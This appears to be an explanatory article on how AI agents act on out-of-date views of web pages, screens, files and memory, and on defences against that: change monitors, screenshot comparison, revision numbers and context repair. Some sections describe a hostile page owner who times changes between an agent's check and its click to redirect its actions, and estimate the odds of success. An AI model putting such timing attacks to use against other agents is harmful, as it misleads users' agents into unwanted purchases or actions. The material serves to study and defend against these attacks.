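# How AI agents check the current state of websites and services before acting

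## How an agent sees a system, and how its picture goes out of date

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it operate other systems. It can search a shop, fill in a form, book a table, edit a file or delete a record, usually to carry out a task that a person has described in ordinary language. Open-source projects such as Browser-Use and UI-TARS provide frameworks for agents that work in a web browser, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser has an agent mode that completes tasks on web pages.

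The websites, databases and services that agents use keep changing. Prices move, another customer takes the last seat, or an advertisement loads late and pushes the page down. A system's live state is what it actually holds at a given moment, and every action takes effect on that state. The model, however, works from an observation, which is what the surrounding software shows it of the live state at one moment. An observation is stale if it was correct when it was made but no longer matches the live state. Many agent errors come from acting on stale observations, and some come from acting on a part of the system that the agent never observed.

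### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The agent has reached the ticket page, which lists a price of $500 above a "Buy" button.

The turn starts when the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions, captures the page. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such captures into structured text, screenshots and hybrids of the two. Structured text comes from the document object model (DOM), the browser's live tree of the elements on a page, or from the accessibility tree, a simplified tree that browsers build for screen readers and similar software. The accessibility tree contains elements' roles, names and values. For the ticket page, structured text might list a heading, the text "$500" and a button named "Buy" with an identifying number. A screenshot preserves the layout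 but gives no identifiers, so the model has to find the button in the picture.

The model receives this observation and the task, then outputs the next action. An element-level action points to a page element through a selector or reference ("click element 14"). A coordinate-based action points to a place on the screen ("click at 812, 440"), and the click lands on whatever is there when it arrives. Some agents instead write a short script or call a programming interface. The way an agent reads a page does not determine how it acts on the page. For example, Midscene, an open-source agent that Jiang and colleagues tested, reads structured text but clicks by coordinates.

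The harness then applies the action to the live page. A click that confirms the purchase is a commit, an action with consequences outside the page, while a click that only opens a menu matters little. The page responds, the harness captures it again, and the next turn begins.

The model takes seconds to run between the capture and the click, and the page's own scripts keep running during that time. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured this delay for a desktop agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, from each screenshot to the moment the mouse or keyboard event was sent to the operating system. Over ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Ten tasks on one virtual machine are a small sample, and a faster model would shorten the delay, but Jiang and colleagues give a similar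 range of 5 to 15 seconds for a single reasoning step of a browser agent.

### When an action goes astray

Jiang and colleagues give this a compact notation. The page has a state s, and the agent receives an observation o = O(s), where O stands for whatever the harness captures. Check time is the moment of the observation on which the agent relies, and s_c is the state at that moment. Use time is the later moment at which the action reaches the page, when the state is s_u. The target binding Bind(a, s) is the concrete element or value to which action a refers in state s. The action goes astray when

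s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

An error caused by a state change between check and use is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. It requires that the state has changed and that the same action now has a different target. The second requirement implies the first, since the same action cannot have two different targets in the same state. State changes that don't affect the target are harmless and happen all the time, such as a clock ticking in a corner of the page.

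The element that Bind returns depends on how the agent addresses its action. For the coordinate click, Bind returns the topmost element at that point. If a banner loads above the ticket and moves everything down by 80 pixels, that element may now be a link to another event. For the element-level click, Bind returns the element the reference points to, so the banner makes no difference. If the site has removed the button, the element-level click will usually fail, which is better than clicking something else.

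Read literally, the condition misses an important case. On one of the pages in DYNWEB, the test collection that Jiang and colleagues built, the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is working. The "Buy" button keeps its position and identifier, so Bind gives the same answer at check time and at use time. The click lands where the agent meant it to, and the user pays $100 over the limit. Jiang and colleagues count this as a failure, and their definition of Bind mentions values as well as elements, so it could be stretched to fit. But a click on "Buy" doesn't include the price, which figured only in the model's reasoning.

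It is simpler to add a condition. Let R(s) be the reason for acting, here "the price is at most $600". An action also goes wrong if R was true of s_c but is false of s_u. An action is therefore grounded if, when it takes effect, it still has its intended target and its reason still holds. (Visual grounding, a common term in research on agents, refers to locating an element on a screenshot. An agent can locate the button correctly and still buy at the wrong price.) The distinction between target and reason matters in practice because a remedy for one problem may not fix the other. For example, keeping track of the right button doesn't ensure that the price is still at most $600.

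### Four sources of a wrong picture

A page can change while an agent is deliberating, as with the rising ticket price, even if nobody is attacking the agent. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes homepage, which first loads as a normal reading page and shortly afterwards shows an advertisement over part of it. If the agent chose where to click before the advertisement appeared, its click can land on the advertisement.

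An agent's picture can also be wrong because it relies on a fact read earlier in the task that has since changed. For example, an agent finds three o'clock free in a shared calendar, spends several turns collecting addresses and drafting an invitation, then books the slot, which a colleague has meanwhile taken. A fresh screenshot just before the commit may not help, because the calendar is not on the screen where the agent sends the invitation. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, messaging, travel and office tools. Each task needs at least two tool calls (requests by which a model has the harness run a function). They went through the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and judged that in 56 of the 66, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. This count does not measure how often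 the data changes between calls, and the sample excludes single-call tasks, which cannot have the problem.

Some agents save the structure of a page from an earlier visit so they don't have to work it out again. That saved structure can be out of date even when the prices the agent reads are current. For example, a stored routine might press the third button of a checkout form to complete the order. If the shop has since redesigned the form so that the third button adds insurance, the routine will add insurance instead.

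The agent may also never have inspected the relevant state. Asked to cancel a duplicate order, it cancels the latest one without opening the order list to see whether there are two. It assumed there was a duplicate instead of checking, so it had no earlier observation that could go stale. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with every observation, because each one leaves something out. A screenshot of the top half of a form doesn't show a ticked box further down. In both cases, code that watches for changes since the last observation would report none, and the action would still be wrong.

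### The same problem in file systems

Programmers knew about the gap between check and use long before web agents existed. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues) traces the description to McPhee, who wrote in 1974 about the interval between a validity check and the operation that depends on it. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) explains the best-known instance, in Unix, step by step.

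Some Unix programs run with administrator privileges on behalf of an ordinary user. If the user asks such a program to save data to a file, say /tmp/X, the program should do so only if the user has permission to write to that file. It therefore calls the system function access to check the user's permission and, if the user has it, calls open on the same path and writes the data. Between the two calls, the user can replace /tmp/X with a link to the system's password file. The program then uses its administrator privileges to write to the password file, although it checked the user's permission for a different file. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

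This happens because Unix follows a path name from the beginning at every call, directory by directory, and arrives at whatever is there now. Like a screen coordinate or a selector on a web page, a path name is a set of directions for finding something, and the directions can lead somewhere else the next time.

The interval in these programs is tiny. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, counted 15 instructions of the program's own code between the two system calls in their test program. On a single-processor machine running FreeBSD, their attack succeeded 14 times in a million attempts, but on a dual-processor Sun, where another process can run at the same time, it succeeded 117,573 times. The access function dates from 1979, and the Linux manual's *access(2)* page still warns programmers against using it in this way. An agent that deliberates for six seconds leaves a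 much longer interval, and a busy web page may change in that time even without an attacker.

Unix programmers have two classic remedies.

One approach is to bind early to a stable reference. The program opens the file once, receives a file descriptor, which is a handle that leads directly to the file, and uses it for all its checks and writes. Bishop and Dilger explain that another process can then rename, delete or replace the path but cannot make the descriptor refer to a different file. They also distinguish between binding a name to a different object and altering the object itself. A descriptor guards only against the first. If someone rewrites the file's contents, the program still has the right file but with the wrong contents, just as an agent can have the right button after the price has changed.

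The other remedy is to merge check and use into one operation. Another process can act between two Unix system calls but not in the middle of one, because each call is atomic. Dean and Hu suggest an option for `open` that would make it apply the ordinary user's permissions, so that one call both checks and opens the file. The Linux manual recommends a method that already works on Linux. The program temporarily takes on the user's identity and calls `open`, which fails if the user lacks permission.

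Dean and Hu prove that checking more often cannot protect a program against an attacker who can always act at the right moment. The attacker puts the harmless file in place before each check and the sensitive file in place before every other operation. Every check passes, all the other operations touch the sensitive file, and the program finds no inconsistency however many checks it makes. The argument extends to any setting with no single operation that both checks a thing and acquires it.

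The theorem is a worst-case result that assumes an opponent who controls the timing. Ordinary changes, such as a ticket seller's price updates, aren't timed to fall between an agent's check and its action, so checking again shortly before acting does reduce errors. The assumption is more plausible on a hostile page. Dean and Hu tried to get around their own theorem by having the program repeat its checks so many times that no attacker could plausibly win every race. Tsafrir and colleagues recount how, within a year, another team found a way to win almost all of them.

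### Why a browser offers neither remedy in general

On a web page, the closest equivalent to a file descriptor is a direct reference to a DOM element, which gives some protection. But if a script replaces a button with an identical new one, the reference no longer points to anything on the page. A selector will find the new button, but only because it searches the page again each time, just as a path name is looked up again each time. An agent that clicks by coordinates has no stable reference at all. Even a valid reference to the button doesn't stop the price beside it from changing.

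Combining the check and the action into a single step is harder, and Jiang and colleagues identify this as the root cause. A page changes through its own scripts, timers and network responses, and the browser treats the agent's click as just another input event. No standard mechanism lets an outside program pause the page while it decides what to do. Human users don't need one, and it would interfere with sites that rely on continuous updates. Even when Jiang and colleagues had code check the page for changes immediately before each click, a gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. Without that check, the gap was the roughly 10 seconds the agent spent planning. They propose new browser features to close the remaining gap, including one that briefly freezes the region around the target.

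When the harness controls both the read and the write, it can shorten the gap between them by itself. Lilienthal and Hong fused pairs of tool calls into single tools, so that the model no longer had to run between the two steps. In a simulated Slack workspace, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. They describe the fused calls as atomic, but the data can still change during those 0.07 seconds.

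Even if the page in the browser were frozen, the number of tickets left could fall to zero, because that number is stored on the seller's server. The service itself has to check records of this kind, for instance through a conditional write, a request that it carries out only if a stated condition still holds when the request arrives.

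## Pages that change while the agent is deciding

The late advertisement on the Forbes homepage is poorly suited to experiments because only Forbes controls when it appears. Jiang and colleagues therefore built their own pages, which change on a fixed schedule, for their test collection, DYNWEB.

### Fourteen cases and ten agents

DYNWEB concerns changes within a single turn of the agent's loop, whereas TOCTOU-Bench, by Lilienthal and Hong, concerns those between one tool call and a later one. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A layout change adds, moves or covers elements. A data change alters a value, such as a price, without moving the elements. A state expiry invalidates a step that was valid a moment earlier, though the page may look the same.

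Nine of the cases run on these built pages. On the layout pages, a subscription pop-up covers the link to an article, a rotating display switches from one advertisement to another, and an advertisement that loads late shifts a product's position. One data page is the ticket shop with the rising price. The page after the purchase button doesn't show the new price either, so the agent can't notice the change there. On the other data pages, a share price starts to fall when the agent has been told to buy only while it rises, a product sells out, and the bidding in an auction passes the user's limit. The expiring states are a one-time password and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out), each with a countdown.

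The remaining five cases use real sites. eBay and Amazon rotate promotions on their homepages, and the agent had to click a particular one. It had to report the current price of Apple shares on Yahoo Finance and of Bitcoin on CoinMarketCap. It also had to fill in a cell in a Google Sheets spreadsheet that several people can edit at once.

Each case has a short instruction and a test of the outcome, such as "must open A". The tasks are easy so that a failure points to timing rather than confusion about what the user wanted. Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

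| Kind of change | Built pages | Real sites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Pop-up, rotating advertisement, late advertisement | eBay, Amazon | 7 of 10 |
| Data | Ticket price, share price, stock level, auction | Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap, Google Sheets | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | One-time password, CAPTCHA | None | 10 of 10 |

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use passed all five layout cases and failed the other nine. The remaining seven agents, including Midscene, UI-TARS-desktop and the sample agents that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, failed all 14 cases.

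The results are this uniform partly because of how the tests were designed. The pages built for the tests are meant to change during planning, and an agent that doesn't look again before acting can't notice the change. Similarly, every agent will fail a countdown shorter than one planning step. On the two price sites, the quoted price often changes before the agent can answer, so nearly any answer is slightly out of date, though usually harmlessly. DYNWEB therefore gives good evidence that common agents have no protection against changes of this kind, but it doesn't measure how often such changes spoil an ordinary errand.

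### Why a reference protects the button but not the price

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use direct their actions at page elements. If a carousel rotates from item A to item B before the agent clicks, the link to A is typically still in the DOM but hidden. A reference to that link still opens A, while a click at the same coordinates opens B.

Midscene reads the structure of the page but clicks by coordinates, and it failed every layout case, so how the three successful agents act, rather than how they read the page, evidently protected them. That conclusion rests on one agent, but the mechanism is simple enough to make it convincing. Jiang and colleagues add that element-level actions can also go wrong, for example when a page changes its identifiers or hides the target.

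Better targeting doesn't help with the ticket price, because the "Buy" button was already the right target. Something has to read the price again just before the click and compare it with the limit.

### How long the gap lasts and how often it matters

The delay Xu measured between screenshot and action varied widely, averaging 6.51 seconds over the ten tasks with a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds. On a simple checkout page, the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 4.06 seconds. One step with another model, Qwen3.6-plus, took 35.2 seconds. For agents on Android phones, Xu cites a range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds.

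Most of this delay comes from running the model, but a faster model wouldn't remove all of it. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate computers, transferring a screenshot from the virtual machine took about 0.2 seconds, and a request to carry out an action usually took another 0.15 seconds. At those speeds, even a model that answered instantly would act on a screenshot about a third of a second old.

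*One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) distinguishes four moments in a step: the change in the environment, the observation, the agent's choice of an action, and the arrival of that action at the application. The same model delay can be harmless or make the action fail, depending on the relative timing of these moments. An action can be right when the agent chooses it and still arrive after the application's deadline, as with the one-time password.

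For ordinary pages, a small calculation gives a feel for the risk. Suppose that changes that matter to the action arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second. The chance that at least one of them falls in a gap of g seconds is

1 − e^(−λg).

If a page changes once a minute on average, the chance that it changes during a ten-second gap between the agent's check and its action is about 15%. With a gap of 0.13 seconds, the chance is about 0.2%. Rates of change vary widely on real pages, from a government form that stays the same for months to an auction in its last minute.

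Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, recorded the screen ten times a second while agents worked through 100 desktop tasks from OSWorld. In the ordinary loop, about 17% of executed steps were stale for both models they tried, meaning that a change on the screen had invalidated an action that was valid when the model generated it. The figure is an estimate, because they inferred staleness from changes in the recorded pixels, but it is surprisingly high for a benchmark whose screens are mostly static. Their timings for the larger model imply roughly 29 steps per task, of which about five would be stale. The agent still completed 66% of the tasks, so many stale actions evidently do no lasting damage.

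A page's owner can also change it on purpose. Jiang and colleagues consider an owner who controls a site's content and timing but has no access to the agent, its model or the browser, and whose site works normally for human visitors. The owner might want to stop the agent from finishing, send it somewhere else, or have it do something that profits the site. Unlike an ordinary advertisement, such a change can be timed to happen after the agent looks at the page but before it acts. The model may reason correctly about what it saw, so training it to distrust suspicious text doesn't help.

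### Recording changes during planning

Jiang and colleagues propose a form of pre-action validation as a countermeasure. Because the model can't monitor the page while it is planning, code inside the browser monitors it, using two functions that browsers already provide.

The harness starts monitoring the page when it captures it. It uses a MutationObserver, a browser function that reports edits to the DOM, to record elements that scripts add or remove, text changes, and changes to selected attributes, such as an element's link address, its label for screen readers, or whether it is disabled or hidden. The selection leaves out purely cosmetic edits, such as a new background colour. The harness also attaches a ResizeObserver, which reports changes in size, to every element currently visible.

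The model then plans its action as usual while the two observers add to their lists. Just before sending the action, the harness checks both lists. If both are empty, it sends the action. If either contains a record, it discards the action and alerts the user that the page has changed.

On the ticket page, the rise to $700 changes a piece of text, so the MutationObserver records it and the click never happens. The code doesn't need any logic for prices or the user's limit. It handles a moved button and a changed price the same way, which element references could not do.

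Jiang and colleagues added this check to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. They counted a case as triggered if even one run went wrong. The agent triggered every case without the check and none with it. They also tried telling the agent to be cautious about page updates in the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a task), but it still triggered every case. Such a warning can make the model more suspicious of what it last observed, without showing it the page's current state.

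The model takes several seconds per turn, and the check adds less than 0.05 seconds. Both observers run in the background while the model is working, so only the final check of the lists delays the action.

### Blocked actions and finished tasks

The drop to 0% shows that the check stops actions when something has changed. It doesn't show whether the check lets actions through when nothing important has changed, or whether the agent finishes its task. In each of the 14 cases, the relevant change is supposed to happen during planning, so a program that refused every action would also have scored 0%.

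Stopping is the right outcome for the ticket at $700, since the user didn't want it at that price. For the rotating advertisement, stopping is only partly right, because the user wanted A open and it is still closed. For the one-time password, stopping achieves very little. If planning takes longer than the code remains valid, the agent will fail again with the next code, whether the server rejects it or the harness holds it back. A faster agent, or a service that allows more time, would help in that case.

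When the procedure that Jiang and colleagues describe blocks an action, it alerts the user and ends. A user at the screen can tell the agent to carry on, but an agent booking a hotel overnight would stop until morning unless its harness responded to the alert by capturing the page and planning again.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshing advertisements and live widgets will cause unnecessary alerts, but they give no false-alarm rate. This omission is serious because, although they describe the check as looking for changes that could affect the pending action, their written algorithm aborts after a single recorded change of any monitored kind, anywhere on the page.

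By the earlier calculation, the chance that no change is recorded during planning, so that the action can go ahead, is e^(−λg), where λ is now the rate of all recorded changes, relevant or not. If a page produces one record every five seconds on average and planning takes ten seconds, that chance is e^(−2), or about 14%. The agent would need about seven attempts on average to get one click through. If a ticker on the page updates exactly every five seconds, no click would ever get through, even on an unrelated link such as the privacy policy.

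A more selective check would use the two conditions for a grounded action. Write s_v for the state at the moment of validation. The action a is still good if

Bind(a, s_v) = Bind(a, s_c) and R(s_v) is true,

that is, if it still has the same target and the reason for it still holds. An unchanged page guarantees this, but a page can change in a hundred irrelevant places and satisfy it too. The difficulty is that the harness would need to have R in a form it can test, for example "the number in this element is at most 600". At present R usually exists only somewhere in the model's reasoning. Getting the model to state it along with each action would be extra work, and the model could leave something out.

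The check can also miss a change. Jiang and colleagues rely on the ResizeObserver to notice overlays because, they argue, an overlay displaces the clickable areas beneath it. But a ResizeObserver reports changes in size, not position, and a pop-up that floats above a page usually doesn't resize the elements beneath it. If a script inserts the pop-up during planning, the MutationObserver will record the insertion, which probably explains the good test results.

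Movement can be harder to detect. If a script moves a button 80 pixels down by editing its inline style, neither list would contain a record, because the button keeps its size and style isn't among the attributes that Jiang and colleagues name for the MutationObserver. A click by coordinates would then miss the button. They also extend monitoring only to frames from the same site, which leaves out many advertisements because these often come from other sites. Nor does the monitoring cover drawings on a canvas, an element for free-form graphics, because a chart there can change completely without any edit to the DOM.

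### The remaining tenth of a second

Even with a perfect record of changes, a gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the last check of the lists and the click, about 1/77 of the planning time. Part of this gap exists because the browser delivers the observers' records with a slight delay, so a change can already have happened while the lists are still empty. The rest is the time the automation software needs to send the click after the check.

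For ordinary changes, reducing the gap this much is nearly as good as closing it, but the owner of a hostile page could time a change to fall within the remaining tenth of a second. This would be difficult because the model's planning time varies, which makes the moment of the check hard to predict.

An appendix to the study works out the odds. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to be anything between a and b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. A change at a fixed time t falls in the gap only if planning ended within the w seconds before t. If w is smaller than b − a, the best chance the owner can get is therefore

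w / (b − a).

With planning times between 10 and 15 seconds and w = 0.13, that is 2.6%. Jiang and colleagues then ran 1,000 trials with the change at 13 seconds, and it fell in the gap in 0.2% of them. In a second series, they picked the time of the change at random from the 10-to-15-second range, and it fell in the gap in 0.3% of trials.

These rates are about a tenth of the formula's upper limit. Some of the difference could arise because actual planning times don't follow the model's distribution and the gap varies in length. The counts are tiny (two and three hits), but chance alone is unlikely to explain so few when 26 were expected. For a purchase or a bank transfer, a few successes in a thousand may still be too many. The formula also implies that better agents could be at greater risk if their planning times are more consistent. If those times varied by only one second, the same gap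 of 0.13 seconds would give the owner up to a 13% chance of success.

Jiang and colleagues suggest checking again after the action to catch errors that the earlier check missed. The agent would observe the result, and a language model would judge whether it matches what the agent intended. This could catch a click that opened the wrong article, and the agent could then go back and try again. The check requires an additional observation and model call at every turn, and the judgment can differ from one run to the next. It also comes too late for a commit such as a purchase, because the payment has already gone through.

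### Comparing the screen instead of the page

A monitor inside the browser has no access to the rest of the desktop. If another program's window opens over the button the agent is about to click, the DOM stays the same. Xu's solution, pre-execution UI state verification (PUSV), takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model used.

PUSV first cuts a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point out of both screenshots and computes the structural similarity of the two squares, a standard measure that equals 1 for identical images. It aborts the click if the result is below 0.92. It then compares the rest of the screen and aborts if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably in brightness. Finally, it checks the list of open windows and aborts if a new one has a word such as "alert" or "security" in its title. The three checks together take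 less than 0.1 seconds. Xu decided against using a language model to compare the screenshots because that would take about five seconds and double the delay at every step.

Xu tested PUSV by having another program on the same computer interfere during the delay. This assumes an attacker who can run software under the user's account, which is much more access than the owner of a web page has. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, PUSV stopped the click in all 180 trials in which a window or banner appeared. The two image comparisons would have stopped all of these clicks without the list of windows.

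In another 45 trials, the interference altered the web page without changing its appearance. PUSV aborted only once, because of an unrelated flicker in the browser. Results with GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus were similar. Xu concludes that a screen check needs to be paired with a DOM check. A DOM check also needs a screen check, since a DOM monitor would have missed the windows.

The thresholds can miss important changes and block harmless ones, a problem the attack trials don't reveal. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, 0.2% of the area outside the target square is about 4,100 pixels, or a 64 by 64 patch. Changing a price from $500 to $700 in ordinary text alters one digit, a few hundred pixels at most, so PUSV will let the purchase through unless the price is close to the button. But a new picture in a banner ad at the other end of the page changes far more than 4,100 pixels and will block the purchase.

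Xu tested for false alarms and found none in 30 trials without interference, but that is a small sample. A check that wrongly stopped one action in twenty would still have about a one-in-five chance of producing no false alarms in 30 trials. The trials also ran on a quiet desktop, where less than 0.05% of the pixels changed per second.

Su and colleagues implemented PUSV from its description and tested it on screens that change more often, using 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, a benchmark with live dashboards, rotating displays and games. After a failed check, the agent could look at the new screen and decide again. With a large model, the agent completed 33.3% of the tasks using PUSV and 39.5% without it. With a smaller model, the figures were 32.0% and 34.7%. The researchers say the agent did worse with PUSV because the check cannot tell a harmless refresh from a change that matters. Most of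 the losses occurred on live dashboards and short-lived notifications.

These results call for some caution because NightWatch competes with PUSV and its developers ran the comparison. The differences are also not much larger than the variation between their three runs, and for the smaller model they are well within it. Still, the direction is what one would expect from a check that treats all large changes alike. The check did no harm on the mostly static OSWorld tasks. With the large model, the share of stale actions fell from 17.4% to 12.2%, and the success rate hardly changed (67.3% against 66.3%). The agent discarded 15 seconds of reasoning per task with the large model and 26 seconds with the smaller one.

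### Numbering the observations

A less demanding safeguard tracks the agent's observations without interfering with the page. *Nexus* (2026), Nexilume Research's description of its platform for running agents on computers and phones, includes one for browser actions. The platform gives every stored observation of a page a revision number. An action can include the revision number of the observation it was based on, and the platform refuses the action if a newer observation exists.

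The experiment used a page with a selection and an "Apply" button. A was selected at first, and the agent planned to apply it. A separate program then switched the selection to B. In one condition, the platform took a new snapshot, revision 2, but the agent sent its old plan with revision number 1. The platform rejected the action both times. When the agent left out the revision number, the click went through both times and applied B.

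In the most informative condition, the selection changed and nobody took a new snapshot. Revision 1 was still the latest, so the agent's action carried a valid revision number, and the page applied B both times. Nexilume Research repeated the experiment and got all the same results. Two attempts per condition are far too few to estimate a rate, but this outcome follows from the rule that the number goes up when the harness takes a snapshot, whether or not the page has changed.

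Revision numbers therefore help prevent mix-ups inside the agent's own software, such as acting on a slow plan that arrives after a newer one has replaced it. They don't detect page changes between observation and click unless the harness takes a fresh snapshot just before acting and compares it with the previous one. The harness would then have to decide which differences matter, as PUSV must.

### What browsers could add

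All these checks run separately from the click, so some time always passes between the two. Jiang and colleagues outline two features that would let the browser itself perform the check and the click as one step.

One option is for the browser to briefly freeze part of the page, such as the target and the area around it, and block new overlays. The rest of the page would keep updating while the harness checked the target, clicked it and released the freeze. The freeze would have to cover the price as well as the button, and it would not affect the seller's server.

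The other is an action with a precondition. The agent would send the browser a click and a description of what must still be true, such as the target's identity, its position, or a digest (a short fingerprint) of the relevant attributes. The browser would test the precondition and perform the click as one step. If the test failed, the browser would return an error, and the agent would look again and make a new plan. This would remove the remaining 0.13 seconds for anything the precondition covers, and an advertisement elsewhere on the page could no longer block the click.

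Browser makers would have to adopt both features. The precondition would also need refinement for cases like the ticket. The identity, position and digest checks only test whether something has changed, so a digest that included the price would block the purchase at $700 but also at $450, which the user would have been glad to pay. To allow the cheaper ticket, the agent would have to send the condition it was given, a price of at most $600, and the browser would have to be able to evaluate it.

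Website owners could reduce the problem now. Jiang and colleagues recommend that they keep buttons in stable positions, avoid needless movement while a page loads, and place advertisements well away from the main controls. These changes would also help people who try to tap a link on a phone just as the page moves.

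## Facts read earlier in a task or in past sessions

An agent that checks only the current page or screen misses changes to a source it read several turns earlier, such as a shared calendar. When it books a slot, its only record of the calendar is a passage in its context (the text that the harness sends to the model at every turn).

### A tool's answer stays in the conversation

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an agent maintains the code of a web shop that ships orders free once they reach a certain total. The agent opens the settings file and finds a threshold of 100. The harness appends the file's contents to the conversation, as it does with every tool result. Someone then lowers the threshold in the file to 50, outside the agent's view. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, although 60 is now enough.

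The agent read the file and reasoned from it correctly. But harnesses usually add new entries to the conversation without revising old ones, so the model receives the 100 in the same form at every later turn, with no sign that the file has changed.

Liu and colleagues count a tool result as stale once a new read would return anything different, even if the answer based on it stays the same. For example, a result is stale if the threshold has since changed to 80, although "no" is still the right answer for an order of 60. They treat tool results as cached copies, like the copies of shared memory that computer processors keep. When one processor writes to that memory, the hardware invalidates or updates the other copies. The researchers' software, Concord, does the same for an agent's context in three steps.

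Concord first records each tool result as it enters the conversation, along with the file, its version, the lines the agent read and the result's position in the conversation. It also keeps an index from each file to every result that came from it. When a file changes, Concord uses this index to find the affected results and invalidates those whose lines overlap with the edit. A change to another setting further down the file therefore doesn't invalidate the result, whereas the page monitor of Jiang and colleagues could stop a click because of a change anywhere on the page.

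Concord then repairs the context. After a small edit, it rewrites the old result in place, so the conversation contains 50 instead of 100. After a larger edit, it omits the old text from the model's input and adds a notice that forces the agent to read the file again.

To test this, Liu and colleagues took 40 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents. They put the documents in a folder and altered a fact in them, such as a date or a name. As soon as an agent had read the altered sentence, a program restored the original. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored documents.

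Three models each attempted all 40 questions, for 120 runs per method. With no help, the agents answered 59 correctly. A one-line alert that the file had been modified raised this to 80. Requiring agents to use a tool that showed the old and new text side by side before they answered raised it to 105. With Concord, the agents answered all 120 correctly and used 46.4% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than with the comparison tool.

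The alert had so little effect because it reports that something has changed but doesn't give the new value, so the agent still has to read the file again. In the logs for one of the models, GLM 5.2, the agent was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread the file after an alert, but in only 6 of 22 when it didn't.

Concord's perfect score comes from favourable conditions. The prototype detects only edits made through the harness's own editing tool. Detecting edits by other programs would require notifications from the operating system. Detecting changes on a remote service would require either notifications from that service or repeated queries, which can miss a rapid change. Online shops rarely notify agents of price changes. The results without Concord may also be too optimistic, because HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia and a model may remember the true answer from its training, which it couldn't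 do for a private shop's new shipping threshold.

Concord also does not correct the agent's own conclusions. If the agent had already written "charge shipping on orders under 100" into its plan, that sentence would remain after Concord corrected the file contents above it.

### Memory kept from past sessions

Many assistants save facts from one conversation for use in later ones, so the time between checking a fact and using it can grow from seconds to months. News can also make a saved fact obsolete without mentioning it.

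*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines an implicit conflict as a case where a later message, together with general knowledge of the world, rules out a belief that an earlier message supported, and no message explicitly withdraws that belief. For example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg at basketball. The new message doesn't contradict the old one, but an assistant that now plans the user's commute shouldn't suggest the bicycle.

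Some implicit conflicts concern a single attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a broken leg affects a user's commute. The STALE benchmark has 400 scenarios covering both kinds. A language model generated the pairs of messages, human experts reviewed and edited them, and the researchers placed each pair within up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation.

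Each scenario comes with three queries, 1,200 in all. One asks directly whether the old belief still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). Another assumes the old belief is true and requests, say, a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third requests a commute plan for the week without mentioning either message. A language model graded the replies, and its grades agreed with human judgments 95.8% of the time.

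The table gives the percentage of correct replies, averaged over both types of conflict.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
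| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the plain models, which were all released by March 2026, and newer ones may do better. It scored much higher on direct questions than on false premises. It could usually work out that the user no longer cycled, but it would still write the maintenance plan.

I would not read the false-premise scores as pure failures of memory, though.

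The request is the latest message in the conversation, so someone who writes that they ride every day may have recovered. Some of the other conflicts are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland mentions a bark scorpion in their boot and relentless dry heat. The benchmark treats the belief that they live in Portland as invalid, but they could be on holiday. In such cases a good assistant might ask before dropping either belief.

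LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the test, often failed to use new information or update old entries. For the direct and false-premise queries, its search returned the new message 77.5% of the time. When it did, the reply was still wrong in 56.1% of the direct cases and 99.0% of the false-premise cases. When a new message arrived, LightMem found the conflicting old entry in 60.5% of cases but judged that only 3.3% of those entries needed an update. The store then held both old and new entries, and the model had to work out which were current while answering.

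Chao and colleagues propose a remedy called CUPMem, which sorts old entries when a new message arrives. A language model extracts possible changes to the user's situation and compares them with old entries, including those in related areas of life. If the user moves house, for example, it also checks entries about the commute. It marks each old entry as still valid, stale, replaced or unresolved. When answering, the model may rely only on valid entries, and the software blocks premises that depend on stale ones.

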